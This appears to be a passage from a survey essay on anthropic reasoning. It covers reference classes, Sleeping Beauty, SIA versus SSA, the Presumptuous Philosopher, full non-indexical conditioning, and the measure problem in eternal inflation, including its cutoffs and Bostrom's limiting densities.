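With the wider class of the United Kingdom and North America, the existence term is the same, but the selection term has a larger denominator, so the result is the Welsh share of this larger population. The authors reconcile the two results with what they call the chain-product rule. When one group lies inside a second and the second lies inside a third, the first group's share of the third is its share of the second multiplied by the second's share of the third. So we can write:

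Welsh share of the whole class = f × (share of the whole class who live in Wales or the United States)

The result from the smaller class, f, is now multiplied by another proportion. If Alice's prior for that proportion does not depend on f, the proportion does not affect what she concludes about f, and her credence that Wales is larger is again 3/4.

According to the paper, the method fails when the reference class is smaller than the population in question. If Alice wants to know what share of the United Kingdom is Welsh but puts only herself in the class, she is certain to be selected, so the denominator drops out. Only the existence term remains, and it favours a larger Welsh population without limit. FIC then becomes full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which updates only on the fact that someone with her memories exists. The paper supports its claim with intuitive arguments and leaves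 a formal theory of reference classes to later work, so it gives no exact definition of "large enough".

### Where the choice comes back

If we rewrite populations as proportions, we need priors for the proportions, and "uniform" can mean several things. Suppose Alice, who is Welsh, asks whether the Welsh make up more than half of the world's people. If she starts with a uniform prior for the Welsh share of the world, her credence after taking account of being Welsh is 75%. If she instead starts with independent uniform priors for the British share of the world and the Welsh share of Britain, it is only 40%. The chain-product rule gives no reason to prefer either way of dividing up the world.

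Priors that depend on each other also cause a problem. Suppose Alice thinks one of these two descriptions is correct and gives each a credence of 1/2.

| | Wales | United States | Elsewhere | Welsh share of the two countries | Welsh share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Wales | 10 million | 30 million | 40 million | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Large Wales | 30 million | 10 million | 200 million | 3/4 | 1/8 |

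If her reference class is the two countries, being Welsh favours Large Wales by 3 to 1 and her credence in it rises to 3/4, but if her class is everyone, her credence stays at 1/2. Both classes include everyone in Wales and the United States. An appendix to the paper gives the extra factor for such cases, which is the expected value of the other proportions for each value of f. According to the paper, dependent priors are normal when people use its method.

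They have a possible reply. When they discuss how early life began on Earth, they show that two apparently conflicting published formulas are compatible because the formulas put different facts into the prior. Alice could similarly update on the fact that she comes from one of the two countries before using the smaller class. This favours Small Wales by 3 to 1, since the two countries have half of the world's people on that description but only a sixth on the other. The two updates cancel, and she gets 1/2 with either class. But she can make this correction only if she already sees herself as a random member of the wider class, so the choice of class has become part of the choice of prior.

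The difficulty is greater when the unknown is a total population, as in the doomsday argument. FIC then uses the same 1/N as SSA, so the size of the class matters directly. In the earlier case where a new species of *Homo* might replace ours, counting only *Homo sapiens* favours replacement over continuation by a factor of 1,000, while counting all of *Homo* barely changes the odds.

If we ask only how many *Homo sapiens* there will be, both classes seem large enough, yet using them leads to different answers. The invariance result is useful for proportions with independent priors, but it does not determine which class to use for the doomsday argument.

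### Is there anything special about observers?

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that these puzzles are not really about observers. In an example from Leslie, three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 in a later one. If you have an emerald but don't know which century it is, SSA gives a probability of 5,000/5,003 that you are in the later one. Burock replaces the people with green balls, three in one group and 5,000 in another. If you hold one of the balls but don't know which group it came from, the same reasoning gives a probability of 5,000/5,003 that it came from the larger one. The difficulty in both cases is that we don't know how the selection works.

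Burock uses wolves to distinguish two situations. If a forest contains either a pack of five or a pack of ten, and someone is certain to show you a wolf, seeing it gives you no evidence about which pack is there. If the forest contains both packs and you spot a wolf at random, the probability that it belongs to the larger pack is 2/3. Burock thinks that SIA uses the second calculation when your situation is of the first kind, since there is only one actual universe and you were certain to find yourself in it.

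The comparison with balls is persuasive, and it fits what Brewer and colleagues say about rocks. But the verdict on SIA assumes that you were certain to exist whichever universe was actual, which someone who accepts SIA denies. Burock replies that the actual universe is already settled, but the result of a coin toss we have not seen is also settled, and we still update our credence in it.

Burock also presents defenders of anthropic reasoning with a dilemma. If observers are essentially first-person, nobody can identify experiences identical to their own in other people, so nobody can count observers. If observers are physical systems that process information, ordinary statistics can deal with them, and we could just as well count ants or robots. In Burock's example, a lost robot reads "You are here" on a library map, updates the variable that stores its location and finds its way out. Defenders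 can accept that observers are physical systems and keep most of their position. SSA would then be ordinary sampling, but we would still have to decide whether to sample from people, ants or robots.

Another objection is that experiences nobody can tell apart should count as a single outcome, as Burock thinks a thousand indistinguishable marbles should. But if an urn holds 999 identical white marbles and one black one, we expect to draw white 99.9% of the time.

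### Doing without a reference class

Tomasik starts from the idea that we should use everything we know. On this view, a reference class is a practical shortcut. To predict how long your marriage will last, you look at other people's marriages because you have too little data about your own. With unlimited data, you would keep narrowing the group until it contained only people almost identical to you.

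In a huge universe, this leads back to the minimal class. Tomasik proposes giving equal credence to being each of the observers you can't tell apart from yourself. His rule helps you work out where you are in a given universe, since most observers with your evidence live where that evidence is accurate. But it doesn't help you decide which kind of universe exists, because any large enough universe contains someone with your evidence.

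Tomasik therefore tries sampling from physical stuff instead of observers. Imagine each universe is a string of bits and you can see three of the bits, 111. Suppose one theory allows 14 three-bit samples, of which one is 111, while another allows 13, of which five are 111. Your observation favours the second theory by a factor of about 5.4. This approach produces no doomsday argument, because the amount of stuff in the universe is the same whether or not humanity dies out, and it gives Eve no reason to think she won't conceive.

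But the approach has its own absurd results. Suppose two theories agree about everything on Earth, but one adds so much empty space that the universe is 10^100 times larger. Sampling by volume favours the smaller universe by a factor of 10^100, even without any astronomical evidence. It is also unclear whether we should sample by volume, mass or computation. If the extra space contains no mass, sampling by mass gives no reason to prefer the smaller universe, so the choice of what to sample by can matter as much as the choice of observers did.

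In a 2015 update, Tomasik gives up most of this reasoning. In his view, if several computers run the same algorithm and you are that algorithm, you are all of the copies at once, so you don't need to divide your credence among them. You can still be uncertain about which algorithm you are. Suppose 100 computers run algorithm A, two run algorithm B, and you can't tell which of the two algorithms you are. Tomasik does not know whether to start with even odds between A and B or to weight each by the number of computers running it.

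## Choosing a self-location principle

People who agree on who counts as an observer can still disagree on Tomasik's question about the two algorithms, which is whether a world should get more credence because it contains more observers who could be you. It should under SIA but not under SSA. Philosophers usually debate this using the Sleeping Beauty problem, which involves only one person and two days.

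### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, experimenters explain their plan to Beauty, and she goes to sleep. They toss a fair coin. However it lands, they wake her on Monday, then give her a drug that sends her back to sleep and erases her memory of the day. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday; otherwise, she sleeps through Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, she can't tell which day it is. What should her credence in heads be?

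The philosopher Adam Elga, who made the problem famous in 2000, answers 1/3. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, sets out Elga's argument in two steps. First, if the coin landed tails, Beauty can't tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday, so she should give "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" equal credence. Second, if the experimenters tell her that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because they wake her on Monday either way and could leave the toss of the fair coin until that afternoon. She should therefore also give "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" equal credence. All three possibilities then get a credence of 1/3, and the coin landed heads in only one of them.

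David Lewis answered 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she already knew that she would wake up at least once without knowing the day, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. She splits her credence in tails equally, with 1/4 for "tails and Monday" and 1/4 for "tails and Tuesday". If she then hears that it is Monday, she rules out "tails and Tuesday", and her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds this ridiculous. A third camp, the double halfers, answers 1/2 both before and after Beauty hears that it is Monday.

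Barlow proves that three attractive rules conflict when the number of observers is uncertain, unless the only uncertainty is whether any observers will exist.

| Rule | What it requires of Beauty | Who gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Observers who can't tell which of several places they are in should give each place equal credence | On tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely | Adlam, as a requirement of rationality |
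| An observer who learns their location should agree with an outsider who has the same information | Once she knows it is Monday, heads is 1/2 | Lewis |
| Before observers learn their location, their credences should match the objective chances | On waking, heads is 1/2 | Elga |

Double halfers appear to keep all three, but they have to change what it means to update on "it is Monday".

If we count each awakening as an observer, SIA gives Elga's answers, because two awakenings could be this one if the coin lands tails, and only one if it lands heads. SSA gives Lewis's answers only if the reference class is limited to Beauty's awakenings. Suppose it also contains N awakenings of other people. Beauty's share of the class is then 1/(N + 1) on heads and 2/(N + 2) on tails. Her credence in heads is 1/2 when N is 0, 3/7 when N is 1, and almost exactly 1/3 when N is a million. Anyone defending 1/2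 with SSA therefore has to explain why the reference class should exclude other people's awakenings.

Neal supports 1/3 by giving Beauty a companion. A Prince sleeps in the same room, and the experimenters wake him on both days however the coin lands, erasing his memory in between. When he wakes, he sees that Beauty is awake too. This had a probability of 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so his credence in heads should fall to 1/3. Beauty has the same information. If each of them uses SSA and counts only their own awakenings, she stays at 1/2 and they disagree for no apparent reason. If they each count both people's awakenings, they agree on 2/5, which nobody had proposed.

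Neal's other example does not involve the memory loss. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has never read. You are a child of this sailor and know all of this, but not which port comes first. Your mother can reason that she had a 1/2 chance of having his child on heads and was certain to have one on tails, so her credence that you are his only child is 1/3, and it would be odd for you to disagree with her.

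A halfer can point out that your mother might have observed that she had no child, whereas you could not have observed that you didn't exist. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should give two people who have shared all their information different credences about a coin. The halfer has to treat how each person got the information as evidence, in addition to the information itself.

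### How the reference class cancels under SIA

In the wide-class version of SSA, the answer moved as we added other people's awakenings. Under SIA it would not have moved, and Neal gives a short proof. For each world, let P be its prior probability, C the number of observers in the reference class, and D the number who have exactly your evidence. SIA first multiplies the prior by the size of the class, giving P × C. We then multiply by the share of the class that has your evidence, D/C:

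P × C × (D/C) = P × D

C has gone, so any other class would give the same result. Rescaling these products to add up to 1 gives the final credences.

Neal applies this to the theory that bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10^21 bacteria for every human. If intelligent bacteria would count as observers, SIA first multiplies the odds on the theory by about 10^21. But you are human, and the probability of that would be only about 1 in 10^21 if the theory were true, so the odds return to their original value. Someone who uses SSA without SIA makes only the second adjustment, and becomes almost certain, without examining any bacteria, that they are not intelligent.

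The proof requires the reference class to contain everyone who has your evidence. Suppose a world contains 10 biological people and 90 digital minds with exactly your evidence. The world's weight is 10P if the class includes only the biological people and 100P if it also includes the digital minds. Under SIA, we can ignore disputes about whether chimpanzees and bacteria belong in the class, but we still have to decide whether a computer could have experiences just like ours.

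### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. In Neal's version, two theories of the universe are equally plausible on ordinary evidence. One implies about ten intelligent species and the other about ten trillion, and we could be any of them for all we know. Physicists are about to run an experiment to test which theory is right. A philosopher who accepts SIA says the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times as likely as the first.

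If the physicists run the experiment and their result favours the ten-species theory by a million to one, the philosopher still has odds of a million to one for the theory with ten trillion species. Stronger results would hardly help because, as Neal says, the chance that an experiment went wrong through fraud, incompetence or bad luck is surely greater than one in a trillion.

Ćirković also objects in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* that SIA is ad hoc, because its supporters introduced it to block the doomsday argument and their other arguments for it are flawed or inconclusive. This objection is weaker against someone who accepts SIA because of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which is unrelated to doomsday.

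Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. One of his reasons is that SSA is just as presumptuous when the extra observers in the larger world can tell that they are not us. In Aaronson's example, the extra observers belong to a trillion nine-legged civilizations. SSA with a reference class of all observers heavily favours the theory without them, while SIA favours neither theory.

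Carlsmith also argues that SSA has a worse fault than the one it shares with SIA, because it conflicts with known chances. Imagine that you are the only person in existence and wear a red jacket. God is about to toss a fair coin, and will create a million people in blue jackets if it lands tails. If the reference class is all people, SSA makes you about 99.9999% confident that the coin will land heads. Under SIA, your credence is 1/2. SSA's result conflicts with the known chance of a fair coin, whereas the philosopher's strange opinion was about cosmology, where nobody knows the chances.

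He also thinks that anyone who accepts 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty has already accepted the reasoning behind the philosopher's conclusion. An argument from Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius supports this. If the experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, each of the four combinations of coin and day has a credence of 1/4. If they then tell her that it is not "heads and Tuesday", three equally likely possibilities remain, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. She now seems to know just what Beauty knows in the original problem. With a trillion awakenings on tails instead of two, the same argument produces the philosopher's odds. To resist it, a halfer must hold that waking up and ruling out "heads and Tuesday" differs from being asleep on that day.

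Carlsmith compares this with population ethics, where some philosophers reluctantly accept that enough barely good lives would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones, because every theory that avoids this conclusion seems to have worse implications. He adds that nobody should be certain of SIA. If you give SIA and SSA equal credence and average their verdicts, your credence in the ten-species theory is about 25%, so you would bet against it but still run the experiment.

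### Where the philosopher's reasoning looks ordinary

Neal distinguishes theories that differ about how densely observers occur from theories that differ about the size of the universe. His example of the first kind is a 1983 theory by the astronomer L. S. Marochnik, under which planets like Earth can form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Suppose that region contains 1% of the stars, a rival theory allows such planets everywhere, and the two theories start at even odds.

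| | Before locating the Sun | After finding the Sun in the special region |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of all intelligent observers | Even | 100 to 1 for Marochnik |
| SIA | 100 to 1 against Marochnik | Even |

To judge between the rows, Neal imagines that the atmosphere of every star contains about a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma. The beings in our Sun discover that it has an inhabited planet, which they take as evidence against Marochnik's theory, on which few stars have one. When they learn that the Sun is in the special region, the evidence against his theory disappears, and they end at even odds. We would reason the same way about a fish species, whose presence in an acidic lake is no evidence about whether it also lives in other lakes.

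The plasma beings' probabilities match SIA's at each stage, even if they don't know the principle. Neal admits that this doesn't refute SSA. If the plasma beings also use SSA and include planet-dwellers in their reference class, they reach odds of 100 to 1 for Marochnik's theory and again agree with us. But they must first favour his theory because it makes beings like themselves less unusual, which is a doomsday-style inference. Neal thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher case supports no clear conclusion when theories disagree about the size of the universe.

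### Does rejecting SIA commit you to doomsday?

To cancel the doomsday shift towards a small total population, you need an equally strong reason to favour a large one before you consider when you were born. Adelstein argues in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* that only SIA provides such a reason.

His examples are meant to show that nobody should accept the result. In one, a machine guarantees humanity a vast future population unless the next 100 hands in a poker game are all royal flushes. The chance of that is about 1 in 10^581, but the population would be so large that a believer in the doomsday argument should expect the royal flushes. In a more modest case, a device will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up as 47. Suppose survival would multiply the total number of humans by 1,000. Under SSA with a reference class of all humans,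 the odds on 47 rise from 1:49 to 1,000:49, a credence of about 95%.

Bostrom defends such results by arguing that good methods can mislead people in unusual positions. Adelstein replies that these people's expectations are unreasonable when they form them, regardless of the outcome, just as it would be unreasonable to be 90% confident of heads because you feel lucky. Ćirković suggests a different defence, that people in these stories should expect something to stop them from carrying out their plans. Adam, for example, should expect not to father a child, rather than expect a deer to appear. Adelstein finds it equally strange that what you expect yourself to do should depend on how many descendants would result.

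SSA's defenders can also leave future people out of the reference class. To block this, Adelstein imagines an Adam who doesn't know that he is the first human. He thinks it equally likely that the first human will have no descendants and that there will be ten billion people in total. For all he knows, he is one of the later people, so he can't easily leave them out of his reference class. When he learns that he is the first, his odds of having no descendants rise by a factor of ten billion under SSA.

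This is a strong case against using SSA with one fixed, wide class, but it is less convincing as a case against every alternative. Bostrom would let Adam change his class when he learns who he is, though this exposes him to the losing trades described earlier. Others accept the conclusion. Bradley, for example, defends both the halfer answer and the doomsday argument in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*. Some other rules avoid the doomsday conclusion without counting observers.

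### Updating on someone's existence

Neal's own rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), is to update only on the fact that someone with your memories exists. Those memories include seemingly irrelevant details, such as the name of your kindergarten teacher, that affect the result. In one of Neal's examples, you are in an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, all numbers being equally likely beforehand. Every subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, 20 subjects becomes about 7.4 times as likely as one. If you also include your age, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding, it becomes 20 times as likely, because each extra subject is another chance for someone exactly like you to take part.

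SIA also gives that factor of 20. The two rules agree as long as your memories are unlikely to occur even once, and differ otherwise. Suppose one world has 1,000 times as many people as another, and let m be the expected number of people with your memories in the smaller world. If each person has the same small, independent chance of having your memories, the Bayes factor for the larger world is approximately (1 − e^(−1000m)) / (1 − e^(−m)) under FNC and always 1,000 under SIA.

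| m | Bayes factor for the larger world under FNC |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 |
| One in a thousand | 632 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 |

Once both worlds almost certainly contain someone with your memories, making one of them larger no longer affects their relative probability. Neal thinks the universe would have to be very large for this to happen. Even if each neuron stored only one bit, there would be about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of human memories, and he estimates that the observable universe contains at most about 10^42 observers.

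Under FNC, as under the minimal reference class, measurements of the background radiation are no longer evidence about its temperature in a universe large enough to belong in the bottom row. SIA still works there, provided the number of people is finite, because many more people get a reading of 2.7 kelvin if that is the true temperature. Neal sets such universes aside for most of his paper, which is reasonable for thought experiments about coins but less reasonable for cosmology.

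A related rule, Christopher Meacham's compartmentalized conditionalization, separates beliefs about the world from beliefs about your place in it. You first update your credences in worlds on the fact that someone has your evidence, then divide each world's credence among the people in it who have that evidence. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, if Beauty's two possible awakenings are exactly alike, someone has her evidence whether the coin lands heads or tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Someone also hears "it is Monday" on either outcome, so her credence is still 1/2 after she hears it, which is the double halfer position.

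But real awakenings differ in small details. For example, a fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Neal points out that Beauty's exact experience, including the fly, is then about twice as likely to occur on tails, because she wakes twice. FNC therefore gives 1/3 for heads, and so does compartmentalized conditionalization, because its first step is the same update. It is hard to believe that the right answer depends on such small differences between awakenings.

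### One universe or many

These rules also disagree less than one might expect about whether our universe is the only one. Many physicists think a universe with laws like ours was very unlikely to permit life, and some take our existence as evidence for a multiverse, in which life was bound to arise somewhere. The philosopher Ian Hacking compared this inference to that of a gambler who sees a double six and concludes there must have been many earlier rolls, even though earlier rolls don't make a double six on this roll any likelier.

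Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, reply that "this universe" is harder to interpret than "this roll". Suppose there may be a Universe One and a Universe Two, and nobody in either can tell which one they are in. The chance that Universe One has life doesn't depend on whether Universe Two exists. But you don't know that yours is Universe One, so you can't assume this chance is also the prior probability of life in *your* universe.

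"Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence" shows that SSA, SIA and compartmentalized conditionalization all count life in our universe as evidence for a multiverse, at least in an idealized setting, and proves that any rule meeting a few reasonable conditions will do the same. The rules differ about how strong the evidence is. A simple illustration compares a single universe with a multiverse of 1,000 universes, where your only evidence is that you are alive.

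| Chance of life in each universe | SIA | SSA or compartmentalized conditionalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | About 1,000 |

Under SIA, how unlikely life was makes no difference, because a multiverse has 1,000 times as many expected observers either way. Under the other two rules, the evidence for a multiverse comes entirely from the unlikelihood of life.

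Alternatives to SIA can also look presumptuous when the evidence is detailed. Isaacs and colleagues imagine giving a multiverse of 10^100 universes a prior of one in a million, then reading a 410-page book of random letters. If you update only on the fact that someone reads exactly this book, the odds on the multiverse rise to about 10^94 to 1. So someone who rejects SIA because of the Presumptuous Philosopher and adopts FNC or compartmentalized conditionalization can end up about as confident in a large universe as the philosopher.

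### Must you have these credences at all?

Adlam holds that nothing determines how to divide credence among identical observers in one world. This position depends on a distinction between pure and superficial self-location. Suppose you wake up without a clock and wonder whether it is six or seven. This is only superficially a question about where you are in time. In each possible world you woke at a single time, and biological processes determined when. Anyone could ask how long you slept, and evidence about your sleeping habits helps answer the question.

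Suppose that a machine makes two identical copies of you, and technicians dye the left copy's hair blue and the other copy's hair green. Before looking in a mirror, each copy can know every physical fact about the room and still wonder which copy they are, so their uncertainty is pure. If one dye made the eyes sting, the uncertainty would be superficial, because an outsider could also wonder whether the copy with sore eyes has blue hair.

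Adlam argues that pure self-locating credences reflect what we care about. If the copies want to maximize their total winnings, they should bet as if each were equally likely to be either copy. If they care twice as much about the blue-haired copy, they should bet as if they were twice as likely to be that copy. On this view, the goal determines the odds, whereas in ordinary betting you still have to find out the odds after choosing a goal.

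Elga also argues for equal credences without appealing to betting. A coin with a 10% chance of heads is tossed while Al and a duplicate are asleep, and then both wake. In a second version, only one of them wakes, and he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. His credence in heads should clearly be 10%. Elga argues that in the first version, Al's credence in heads conditional on that same either/or should also be 10%. If *a* is his credence in being Al, then 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) must equal 0.1, so *a* must be 1/2. Adlam objects that the second version is a superficial case, since each possibility belongs to a different world, and that an answer for a superficial case need not apply to a pure one.

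*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) gives the best reply to Adlam. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo argue that, if a theory is true, the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly is largest when each observer reasons as a random member of the group who share their beliefs about themselves and their surroundings. They also weight possible universes by the number of such observers, as SIA does. Adlam would answer that aiming for the largest fraction of observers is itself a choice about whose beliefs matter. That is true, but for someone who wants true beliefs, counting each observer equally is a much more natural aim than giving some observers more weight than others.

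Azhar and colleagues also warn that without an assumption of this kind, observation could hardly rule out any theory. Adlam concludes that purely self-locating information should never change our credences about what the world is like. This view faces the problem Azhar and colleagues describe, because in a very large universe it has the same trouble with measurements as FNC.

Adlam regards the Presumptuous Philosopher as wrong to settle a question in physics this way, whatever principle he uses. But SIA compares whole worlds by counting the observers in them, so freedom to divide credence *within* a world does not by itself refute it. That freedom also does not by itself make Beauty a double halfer. Under ordinary updating, her credence in heads could be 1/2 both before and after she hears that it is Monday only if she gave Tuesday no credence. Adlam reaches both conclusions by adding a rule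 that arbitrary credences about who we are should not affect our credences about the world. Compartmentalized conditionalization is one way to follow that rule.

To compare the principles, suppose a fair coin toss decides between a small world of 10 people and a large world of 1,000, all in numbered rooms. You wake up without knowing your room number, then see that it is 7. The table gives your credence in the large world. Everyone's experiences are identical until they see their numbers, except in the row marked otherwise.

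| Principle | Number unknown | You are in Room 7 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of all people | 50% | 1% |
| SSA, minimal class | 50% | 50% |
| SIA | 99% | 50% |
| FNC or compartmentalized conditionalization | 50% | 50% |
| The same two rules, if everyone has different and very unlikely memories | 99% | 50% |
| Adlam's view | 50% | 50% |

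## Comparing infinite numbers of observers

Every credence in that table comes from dividing one number of people by another. In an infinite world both numbers can be infinite, and the ratio then depends on the order in which people are counted, as it did with the blue and red rooms.

### One list, two answers

Norton (2018), in *Eternal inflation*, repeats an illustration by the physicist Alan Guth, who asks what fraction of the whole numbers are odd. In the usual order, odd and even numbers alternate, so the odd share of a long stretch approaches 1/2. Now write one odd number, then 999 even ones, then the next odd number, then the next 999 even ones:

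1, 2, 4, …, 1998, 3, 2000, 2002, …

Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share of odd numbers approaches 1/1000. Guth's own reordering lists two odd numbers for each even one, which makes the share 2/3.

If you reorder a finite list of whole numbers so that even numbers come up more often than odd ones, the even numbers will run out and leave a block of odd ones at the end. An infinite list never runs out of either, so the share of even numbers depends on the order in which you list them. Likewise, if infinitely many people are like you and infinitely many are not, even a complete register of who exists would not determine what share of people are like you.

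### Eternal inflation

Most cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a period of extremely rapid expansion driven by a field called the inflaton. Inflation stops in a region when the field there falls to a certain value, and the region then fills with hot matter. Quantum fluctuations can push the field back up in a few patches, which keep inflating while the surrounding regions stop.

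Those patches are rare, but they grow very fast. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (Tomberg and Dimopoulos, 2025) gives a condition for when their growth outweighs their rarity. Each time space stretches by a factor of e (about 2.7) in every direction, its volume grows about twentyfold. If at least a twentieth of the inflating space is still inflating after each such stretch, the inflating volume never shrinks to nothing, and inflation is eternal.

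Eternal inflation produces infinitely many "pocket universes" where inflation has stopped, and ours would be one of them. Janssen (2026) explains in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* that the constants of nature could differ from pocket to pocket if string theory, or something like it, is right. To test such a theory, physicists want to know what most observers would see if it were true. But the theory predicts infinitely many observers who see what we see and infinitely many who see something else. The measure problem is the problem of finding a justified way to compare these two groups.

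### Three cutoffs

The usual approach is to count the observers of each kind in a finite region of spacetime, enlarge the region, and find the limit that each kind's share approaches. The rule for choosing the regions is called a cutoff.

The proper-time cutoff uses imaginary clocks, one drifting freely from every point in a finite patch of space. All the clocks run for the same length of time, and physicists count the observers in the region the clocks have swept through. They then let the clocks run longer and count again.

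The scale-factor cutoff uses the same clocks but stops each one when the space around it has expanded by a chosen factor, however long that takes. Suppose two regions start at the same size, and one doubles in width every second while the other doubles every ten seconds. After ten seconds, the fast region is 1,024 times its original width and the slow one is twice its original width, so the fast region has 134 million times as much volume. The proper-time cutoff compares these two volumes. If we instead stop each clock when the space around it is 1,024 times its original width, the two regions have equal volumes, although the slow one takes 100 seconds to reach that size.

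The causal patch cutoff follows a single clock. It counts only observers who could have received a light signal from an early point on the clock's path and could send one to a late point. We then move the early point earlier and the late point later. The count always leaves out most of the universe, because light from there cannot reach the clock.

### What the cutoffs predict

The proper-time cutoff badly mispredicts what we observe. New pockets form so quickly that whenever the clocks stop, nearly all the pockets are brand new. Guth estimates that the number of pockets multiplies by about e^(10^37) every second. For each observer in a universe as old as ours, there would be about e^(10^37) observers in universes one second younger. Guth calls this the youngness problem. If this cutoff were right, we should expect to live almost immediately after our Big Bang and to measure background radiation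 far hotter than the 2.7 kelvin we observe.

Under the scale-factor cutoff, the advantage of being younger depends on how much a universe expands over the difference in age. Ours expands so little in a second that being one second younger gives a universe an advantage of less than one part in 10^17.

But the scale-factor cutoff also has an odd consequence, because some observers are still alive when the counting stops. The number of pockets that have reached our stage doubles every time the volume of space doubles. So wherever we put the cutoff, half the observers counted at our stage reached that stage during the last doubling before it. The volume of our own universe will double in roughly 3.5 billion years, so about half of all observers in our position hit the cutoff within that time. In 2010 the physicist Raphael Bousso and colleagues argued that anyone who takes probabilities from a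 cutoff must treat this as a real chance that time will end. They put the chance at 50% within 3.7 billion years, which corresponds to an expected wait of about five billion years.

If the cutoff is only a mathematical device, it can make you change your credence without a reason. Suppose you toss a fair coin, then sleep for a minute if it lands heads or for 3.5 billion years if it lands tails. Many people across the pockets do the same. Only half as many long sleepers as short sleepers wake before any given cutoff, so when you wake, your credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Yet you were certain that you would wake, and you learned nothing about the coin by waking. The change would make sense if time really ended at the cutoff, because half the long sleepers would never wake.

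The cosmological constant, the energy of empty space that speeds up cosmic expansion, provides another test. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated how large it could be without preventing galaxies from forming, and astronomers later measured a value not far below that limit. Whether our value is typical depends on the region in which we count observers. *Anthropic Likelihood for the Cosmological Constant and the Primordial Density Perturbation Amplitude* (2011) compares three measures. The pocket-based measure counts observers in a region that stretches along with space. The scale-factor measure in effect counts them in a physical volume, and the causal patch measure in a Hubble volume, whose size depends on the expansion rate. When the constant is large, both volumes are smaller than the stretching region, so these two measures give less weight to universes with large constants. This makes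 the value we observe quite typical.

Linde's *Sinks in the Landscape, Boltzmann Brains, and the Cosmological Constant Problem* proposes treating the measure as part of the theory and discarding measures that make obviously false predictions. For example, a measure fails if it implies that most observers are Boltzmann brains, as some versions of the pocket-based measure do. Linde finds that a measure based on volume at equal ordinary time passes this test, but measures of this kind have the youngness problem. The causal patch measure avoids comparing total volumes, but its results can depend on where the chosen clock starts, so it needs a theory of initial conditions.

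### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have not agreed on a measure. Janssen calls the problem unsolved. Shimon (2026), in *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology*, counts it among the main difficulties of inflation, because different cutoffs lead to widely different predictions. Azhar and colleagues restrict their method to universes of finite volume and expect it to extend to infinite ones once someone finds the right measure.

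Tomberg and Dimopoulos are more optimistic, since most approaches lead to similar conclusions. They use volume weighting to argue against a class of models in which inflation produces black holes. In these models, some regions keep inflating inside the black holes and produce endless further universes, most of which are too uneven on large scales to match what we see. The models also contain an ordinary universe that does match, but it makes up a tiny share of the total volume. Tomberg and Dimopoulos accept that whether this rules the models out depends on one's view of the measure problem.

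*Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (2026) has a cleaner example of disagreement. It examines a conjecture that inflation never lasts long enough to stretch the smallest meaningful lengths to cosmic size, and compares two ways of calculating the fraction of the universe's volume that violates it. One uses the scale-factor cutoff and the other keeps only histories in which inflation ends, but both assume the same physics. They agree when inflation is not eternal. When it is eternal, the fraction approaches 1 under the scale-factor cutoff but is very small under the alternative.

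### Bostrom's growing spheres

The simulation argument depends on the fraction of people like us who are simulated, which is also undefined if infinitely many are simulated and infinitely many are not. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, suggests using a limiting density. One would draw a sphere around a point in spacetime and find what share of the observations inside are of the relevant kind. The limiting density is the value this share approaches as the sphere grows without limit.

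Simulated people may seem to live in a different space, so Bostrom centers the sphere on the computer that ultimately runs our simulation, at the bottom level of reality, and expands it at that level. If computers there are spread evenly and every large sphere contains nine simulated people for each unsimulated one, the limiting share of simulated people is 90%, even though both populations are infinite.

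Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, shows that the choice of starting point does not change the answer, provided the limit exists and observer density has a maximum. Two huge spheres with different centres overlap almost completely, and the regions outside the overlap contain too few observers to affect the limit.

Without a maximum density, the slivers can matter a lot. Suppose a road has a wall across it, and the number of people per kilometre doubles with each kilometre from the wall in either direction. If we start at the wall and expand a stretch of road equally both ways, half the people in it live east of the wall. If we start one kilometre east of the wall, the stretch eventually reaches two kilometres further east of the wall than west of it. As it grows, the east approaches four times as many people as the west, or 80% of the total. Inflating space has a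 similar problem, since most of its volume is always close to the cutoff. The starting point also matters if there are several unconnected universes, because an expanding sphere never leaves the one it starts in.

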